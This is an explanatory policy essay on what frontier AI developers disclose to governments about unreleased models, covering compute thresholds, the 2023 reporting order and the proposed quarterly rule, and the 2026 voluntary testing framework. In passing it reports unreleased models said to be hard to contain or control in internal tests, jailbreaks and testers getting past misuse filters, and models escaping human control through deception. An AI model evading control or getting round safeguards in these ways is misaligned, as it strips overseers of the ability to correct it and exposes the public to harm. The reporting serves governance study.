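# What frontier AI developers should tell governments about unreleased capabilities, and when

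## What does a developer know before release that a government does not?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Such a company has a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, its staff measure how well the model writes software, breaks into computer systems or helps with making a biological weapon, and they start to use it in their own work. Governments have good reason to want the results, but they mostly get them only if the company shares them. Disclosure policy covers what a company should tell a government about an unreleased model, whether finished or still in training, and how early.

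Four government bodies matter most here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar testing under voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets a classified threshold for hacking ability, and a 2026 executive order covers models above it.

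### From training plan to public release

Before a training run starts, the developer has chosen the data and the chips, and can calculate fairly closely how much computing the run will need. It knows much less about what the model will be able to do. More computing lowers a model's prediction error in a predictable way, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, but the developer can't tell from the expected error whether the model will be good at hacking. An outsider may see a data centre going up, but the run itself is usually a commercial secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early news of a run as sensitive business information.

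During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions of the model, called snapshots. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a public account of the model's test results, dated 7 April 2026) describes early signs during training that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, six weeks before the date on the card.

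Capability testing happens at the same time. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Mythos Preview, along with a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. The tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

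Developers tend to become sure of results like these gradually. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level. So for some weeks the company seriously suspected this but had not confirmed it, and a disclosure rule has to specify whether developers must report during such a period.

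Developers also don't know exactly what their models can do. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so the company relied on trends and its own staff's impressions. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges oversights, discovered late, that could have led it to underestimate the model. The assessment a developer gives a government is therefore a judgement, and sometimes an unreliable one.

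Next, the developer uses the model internally and learns things that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build new tests. A model at this stage can also be riskier than the eventual product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and may be able to read the company's code, change some of it and launch training runs.

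Trusted partners come next, meaning organisations that get a model before the general public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of them for defensive security work, and had outside groups, including government organisations, test it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI similarly gave trusted testers first access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Members of the public cannot try a model and publish what they find until it is released.

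Real development is messier than this sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides it into just three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Kwon and Casper add that developers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems, with no version number to mark the change. The model a developer described to a government in March may therefore differ somewhat from the one its staff are using in May.

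### Why release is a poor place to start

If the duty to disclose began at public release, a government would hear about Mythos Preview's successors only after the developer had been using them for weeks or months. It might never hear about other models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider can keep a model in internal use for its whole life.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, then its strongest named model.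 That account had a cut-off date of 15 July and came out a month later.

By late November the reported gap was much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and only use them internally, and some thought training should stop altogether. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

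This evidence is limited, because the sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a test score. Some public evidence points the same way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kwon and Casper therefore overstate slightly when they write that internal use generates no outside signals. It generates a few, but only after a proof is finished or a break-in has happened, which is too late for a warning.

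This is unlikely to be temporary. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also said that the need to earn money from the models, leaks, and a culture of boasting could push the other way. One participant described a compromise in which a company keeps its best model and sells cheaper ones trained from it. Customers would then see a steady flow of new products without knowing how far these lagged behind the internal model.

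Outsiders who want to look more closely currently need the company's consent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four research organisations would examine its models and monitoring on site, under protocols covering what they look at and when they publish. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asks about an internal research model involved in an incident in June, and complains that the company refused to provide information that members of Congress had requested earlier. Kwon and Casper contrast this arrangement with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing.

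### What early knowledge is worth, and what it costs

The most concrete benefit is time to fix things. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, early access could help the software's maintainers find them before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates this benefit with a game-theoretic model of a defender and an attacker. Under public release, both get the newest AI model at once. Under pre-release, only the defender gets it, and the attacker has the previous generation. With values calibrated to recent models, the head start cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26, about a quarter. These figures come from a simulation and are not a forecast, but it seems right that the benefit comes from the defender having a better model than the attacker. That advantage would disappear if the new model were leaked or stolen.

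Early knowledge also lets agencies prepare for attacks that no patch will stop, and gives legislators evidence to use in drafting laws. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier regulation is valuable largely because it gathers evidence, so that policymakers can understand a dangerous property before it has clearly emerged. Legislatures are slow, so a law they start drafting on the day a model is released will come too late for that model and probably for the next one.

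Sharing this information also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues worry that details of how a company uses its models would reveal its research strategy to rivals, and that details of its safeguards would help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. They also worry that if a company publicly disclosed that it had moved much of its computing to internal use, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own AI research. Most of these risks are smaller if the company tells a regulator in confidence and gives the public a summary, though each additional person who sees the details could leak them.

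Outside testing also takes time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how longer access gives testers more assurance about a model's safety, but may delay its release and give the developer time to change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

The objection that is hardest to solve by design is that a government that knows about a model before release can pressure the company. In June 2026 OpenAI showed its plans for GPT-5.6 to the US government and then, at the government's request, released the model to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such episodes amount to licensing without a statute, under a framework the White House has not published, and that an administration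 could use it to favour friendly companies. The think tank is a political opponent of that administration, though it accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model. The delay itself is not in dispute, since OpenAI announced the reason for it. Even investors and executives who want government involved asked for clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). This seems to be more an argument for writing down what happens after a disclosure than an argument against disclosing.

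### What can be disclosed, and what a rule has to settle

People use "disclosure" for at least four things. A notification is a short notice that a model, capability or event exists. Anthropic could have sent one on 24 February saying that staff were now using a new model that appeared to be unusually capable. A written report of test results, like the system card, gives the evidence and the developer's interpretation of it. Pre-release access lets a government body test the model itself. A finding is a dangerous result the model has produced, such as a specific flaw in a particular browser.

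The four differ a good deal in how much work they take and how much they reveal. A notification reveals little and takes an afternoon to write. Pre-release access requires staff and secure systems on both sides, but it can uncover problems the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI non-public versions of the filters that screen for misuse. The government testers found several ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A finding is the most urgent of the four and the most dangerous to circulate. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in internet cryptography before announcing them in December 2026.

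Any disclosure rule must specify a trigger (the fact or event that creates the duty), a clock (the time allowed, either between the trigger and the disclosure or between the disclosure and the release), the content and the recipient. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, a developer would report scores on standard tests when it makes a major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days. It would also disclose the models' capabilities and uses, the safeguards on them and the company's internal rules. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted auditors would get the sensitive detail.

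These choices constrain one another. A developer that reports very early can say little because it has not run the tests yet. A long list of recipients also limits what the report can include, because it would be unwise to send a working exploit to so many people.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Before training, the only figure a developer can report with any confidence is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips will perform during the run. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes from FLOPS, a measure of hardware speed. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the developer can calculate in advance that a run of 10^26 operations will take five million seconds,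 or about 58 days.

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators mainly because they can apply before a model's dangerous abilities are known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments would rather tie scrutiny directly to those abilities, but often nobody learns of them until after training or even release. A threshold also spares small companies, because only a few firms can afford training runs large enough to reach it. A common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^26 operations, while the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

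Neither number marks a known point of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a California bill with a 10^26 threshold meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to a different kind of training and to extra computing while answering questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

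*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing thresholds all leave out inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer. The review also cites other ways a developer can reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Even a developer that counts its computing honestly has to make awkward decisions about what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should cover the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted.

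A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. The same review found that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

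Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, though they concede that nobody has found a property of models that is a better proxy than compute. *Beyond Training* would keep compute as a first screen, which seems about right. A government can learn from a compute figure that a large model is coming and who is building it, and that is enough for a notification. But only testing can show whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems.

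## How did the first US reporting rule work, and why did it end?

The first US rule to make developers report on unreleased models used training compute as its trigger. President Biden created it with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Section 4.2 of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The duty applied whether or not the company planned to release the model.

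### What the order required

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by its abilities. The model had to be trained on a broad range of data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons, such as biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not take a model out of the definition.

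For models still in planning, the order set compute thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own:

- more than 10^26 operations of training for a general model
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster, meaning a set of machines in one data centre with fast links between them.

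A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, could finish a 10^26 run in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) and how they were guarded. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, this meant any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require those tests, so a developer that had run none had no results to report. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

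The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for its legal authority. This Korean War-era law lets the president direct and speed up the supply of goods for national defence. The order did not specify which of the act's powers it was using, as Covington pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Commerce later named section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of what US industry can supply. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already ran surveys of this kind, and on 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

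That week the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the purpose was for the government "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But section 4.2 did not require a company to wait for the government's reaction, or even to report its results, before releasing a model.

### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

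The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so in September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would notify BIS by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. It would have seven days to respond to requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time.

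The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, but BIS could add others. After a notification, a company with nothing new to report still had to confirm that every quarter, and could stop only after seven consecutive confirmations. A company that failed to notify could be forced to hand over the information or face criminal prosecution, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

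BIS also adjusted the thresholds. It left biological models to a separate survey, raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, and dropped the condition that a cluster's machines all be in one data centre. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, a choice that could change a total by a factor of two.

### One training run under the proposed rule

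Suppose the rule had taken effect as written at the start of 2025. In February a developer approves a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, to start on 1 September. On the 50,000 chips from the earlier example, the run takes about 116 days and ends around Christmas. If BIS takes about two weeks to send its questions each time, the reports would go as follows.

| Date | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
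| 15 April 2025 (first quarter) | The planned run, because September is inside the window that closes on 15 October |
| By the end of May | Answers on the training plan, the security around it and who will hold the weights |
| 15 July (second quarter) | The same run, still planned |
| 15 October (third quarter) | The run in progress, with about 7.6 × 10^25 operations done |
| 15 January 2026 (fourth quarter) | The run, now complete |
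| By the end of February | Answers that include red-team results for the finished model |

BIS would learn of the run four and a half months before it began, which is very good notice that a large model is coming. It would get much worse notice of what the model can do. The developer could start using the model internally in early January and release it in mid-February, all before sending BIS the test results, and still meet every deadline. BIS could ask about intermediate versions in the autumn, but the proposed text mentioned only the results of a "developed" model and did not make clear whether an intermediate version counted as one. The text also set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so the timing would depend largely on how quickly the bureau worked.

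The government would get even less warning of a run approved late. If the developer approved a run of just over 10^26 operations on 20 April and started it on 1 May, training would finish at the end of June, but the first notification would not be due until 15 July.

Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of the same problem. Under the BIS calendar, the notification for the quarter in which Anthropic's staff began using the model would have been due on 15 April 2026, eight days after the date on the public system card. If the training run was above the threshold, BIS would probably have been notified in an earlier quarter, but would have learned only that it was a large run.

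### Could a wartime production law support routine reporting?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the DPA is for emergencies, that AI is not an emergency, and that the reporting would go on indefinitely. Adam Thierer, quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, had objected to the order itself on the grounds that the DPA is about production, not restriction.

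Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, gives the fullest reply. Section 705 lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. Congress has also widened the act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act outside arms production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024), BIS's head, Alan Estevez, likewise defended the rule as an extension of a long history of such surveys.

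Bullock seems right that the text favoured the government. Thierer's point is weak against section 4.2 in particular, which only required reports. The foundation's point about duration is stronger, since Bullock concedes that earlier surveys under section 705 were mostly one-off studies. The natural gas case doesn't help much here either, because it involved a different power in the act.

Relying on a defence production law also had a drawback that Bullock emphasises less. BIS had to present its interest in dangerous capabilities as a question about military suppliers, so its notice discusses at length how AI models might improve missile launchers and signals equipment. Anyone who had heard Buchanan describe the policy as a safety check could reasonably find this strained. Bullock would have preferred Congress to pass a law explicitly authorising the reporting.

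No court settled the matter. The foundation sued in January 2024, but only for records of why the administration had invoked the act, as Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced. According to Bullock, probably only a developer subject to the rule could have challenged the rule itself, and no leading developer objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

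The worry about precedent had some basis, though. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Lawfare judged that Hegseth probably meant Title I, the act's main power to compel companies, whereas Biden had used only the information-gathering power in Title VII. Even so, Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all.

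### Burden and data security

BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It expected the rule to cover at most 15, which works out to about 333 hours each. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) called this estimate far too low, as did the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Both associations wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions. By Bullock's account, Anthropic also asked for half-yearly reports and more time.

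The estimate may well have been low, because BIS could ask about almost anything. But 333 hours is about two months of one person's work, and even ten times that would be less than the work of two full-time employees, a small expense for a company that can afford a 10^26 run. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but BIS expected the rule to cover only well-resourced technology companies. CCIA made the better argument that BIS would have to read all these answers quickly for them to be of any use.

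Other commenters thought quarterly reporting was too slow. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that developers report unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovery. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from IAPS, a policy research institute, recommended letting BIS request reports between the quarterly dates in case of a sudden breakthrough. These proposals fit the worked example better than the industry's do. Half-yearly reports would have doubled the longest gap in which a developer could plan, train and release a model unannounced. A short extra notice when tests revealed something alarming would have taken little work and reached the government when it mattered.

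Supporters and critics largely agreed about data security. BIS planned to take notifications by ordinary email. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supported the rule, and its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended end-to-end encryption and strict access controls. SIIA wanted a secure portal and an isolated storage system. CCIA wanted BIS to collect less data and to exempt it explicitly from freedom-of-information requests. BIS could rely on existing law only for the last of these requests, because Section 705 prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. That ban wouldn't protect the data from hackers, and BIS never issued a final rule that might have addressed this risk.

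METR also noticed that the proposed regulation referred only to "relevant" red-team testing. The order had named four kinds of dangerous-capability test, which BIS listed in its explanation but not in the regulation itself. METR wanted the regulation to include the list.

### What companies reported before the order fell

In October 2024 the Commerce Department said that developers had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters (*Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The announcement did not name the companies, count the reports or describe any result, and the confidentiality rule in section 705 makes later publication unlikely.

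In its comments, SIIA asked BIS to revise the set of general benchmarks it collected, put less weight on whether a company would "pause" development, and be more realistic about the role of outside evaluators, so the January survey probably covered all three. Few of the answers can have concerned models above the main threshold of 10^26 operations, because BIS wrote in September 2024 that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". There is no public information about whether any report changed what the government did, so the system cannot be judged by its results.

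The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Biden's officials had not published a final rule by then, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, so no regulation required the quarterly reports to continue. On 23 January, Trump signed another order telling advisers to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reported.

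The reporting duty ended because a new president opposed it, before anyone had tried the quarterly system. BIS's power to run industry surveys came from the act and a 2012 delegation, so the new administration could have sent out the same questions itself. In June 2026, it chose a voluntary framework instead.

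## What does the 2026 US framework ask for, and is it voluntary?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to let the government test models that are very good at hacking before outside partners get them. Participation is voluntary. But within four weeks, one company had withdrawn its two best models because of an export ban, and another had scaled back a launch because of a government request. These events probably matter as much as the order's text to a developer deciding what to disclose.

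### How the order came about

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 started the process. The company shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security. It also questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government. It was unclear what authority the White House had to limit the preview, and Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the objection.

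By early May, officials were discussing something more formal. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some of them wanted the government to get new models first, but without any power to block their release. A draft order from that month seems to have gone further. According to the website of Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, the draft required a 90-day government review before release, and the White House pulled it on 21 May. One website is thin evidence that the review was mandatory, but the final order is certainly milder. Ninety days would have been a long wait in this industry, since Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got the first early version.

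### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three agencies 60 days to build the process: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not know what that level is.

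A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. The formal trigger is the model's hacking ability, but in practice the process depends on the developer choosing to ask, because submitting a model is voluntary and the government cannot assess a model it does not know about.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The terms are supposed to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and guard against hackers and untrustworthy insiders. Developers can give this access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though press accounts often count the 30 days back from public release. If the order had been in force for Mythos Preview, government access could have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. This assumes that Anthropic's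 partners got it on 7 April, the date of the system card. Anthropic gave the model only to partners, so there was no public release date to count back from.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could comply with its text by giving the NSA access for one afternoon.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Section 2 lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might get access to covered models. Choosing partners jointly makes sense if the purpose is to give defenders a head start, but it also gives officials influence over which organisations get a valuable product first.

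Unlike President Biden's order, this one does not ask developers to report on planned training runs, the security of model weights or tests for biological weapons. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also does not ask for written test results. Section 2 creates a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for findings such as software flaws. Companies can voluntarily help it confirm flaws and coordinate patches.

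Under the final clause of section 3, which critics and defenders both cite, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3, but it doesn't forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under the clause.

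### CAISI's own agreements

CAISI was already testing models under separate voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. With Anthropic and OpenAI, that made five companies. These agreements predate the NSA's hacking threshold, so they can't depend on it, and a developer can use them for a model the order would not cover.

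The order never mentions CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role and leaves the main technical decision to the NSA. OpenAI had asked for a different arrangement in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it published on the day Trump signed the order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted to make CAISI the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models.

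Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models. Companies could still share models with CAISI, but outsiders would learn less about the results.

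Officials also pressed companies that had not joined. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly called on Meta in late June to submit its models for review. OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. The appeal did not compel Meta to comply, but Meta could see what was happening to Anthropic at the time.

### The export ban and the GPT-5.6 launch

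Soon after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model derived from the more capable Mythos 5. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* gives a detailed account of what followed. The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration and supports what the administration did.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide either model to foreign persons or to anyone outside the United States. Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that restricted the models' hacking abilities. Officials also worried that foreign military intelligence services might use the models.

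US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including its trusted partners, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide the two models to specific trusted partners and their foreign employees, after what it called progress on safeguards. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and has since lifted the rest.

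OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Commerce partly relented, and limited the launch as officials had requested. It had shared the names of the chosen partners with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change of plan "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the full launch followed a day later, after a limited phase of 13 days.

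Commerce used its export-control powers to give Anthropic a binding order, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request. But anyone at OpenAI considering a refusal knew that Commerce had issued the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

### The framework that officials will not publish

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, an official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about publication, the official said that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

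On 4 August officials took companies through the text in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google also sent executives. Companies that were not invited have not seen the text. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that these companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

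Most of what is known about the contents comes from people who attended those briefings and spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
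- Various officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to bring models that were as close as possible to public release, which is surprising because the order refers to models "under development". A nearly finished model is easier to test, and the results are more likely to apply to the released product. But a government that prefers such models will learn about them late. Under the order's timeline, the government could have been testing Mythos Preview in early March.

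Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, but did not make clear whose employees. If this means the developer's own staff, the condition would be burdensome, because they would normally use the model every day for research and coding. It would also be the only part of the framework that restricts internal use.

The exclusion of open models is odd for a different reason. Advance notice is more useful for an open model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did in June. According to Mitchell, officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. They would have trouble getting Chinese developers to take part, though. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)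 said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House still had not released the text. It remained unreleased on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and appears not to have been released since. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether a developer may also share them with foreign governments.

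Some secrecy about the hacking tests is reasonable, because an attacker could learn something from them and a developer that saw them could train its model to do badly on them. These reasons hardly apply to the procedure around the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers can tell whether a review applies to them. An attacker would probably gain little from seeing that screen, or from knowing which office receives a model and how long it has to reply.

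### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. In his account, the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the company may launch it, and export controls are the implied penalty for refusing. Conner also gives a hypothetical example of abuse, in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee.

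Critics on the right have reached much the same conclusion. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had objected to Biden's order in 2023, told Semafor that Trump's approach looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome".

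The America First Policy Institute makes the main case for the order. Companies had already started giving new hacking abilities to defenders before the public, as OpenAI did through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The institute argues that the order makes such programmes standard procedure and gives the government time to strengthen its own networks. It also defends the June export ban, arguing that a company's revenue should not come before Americans' safety. Officials prefer to describe their approach as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the end of September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

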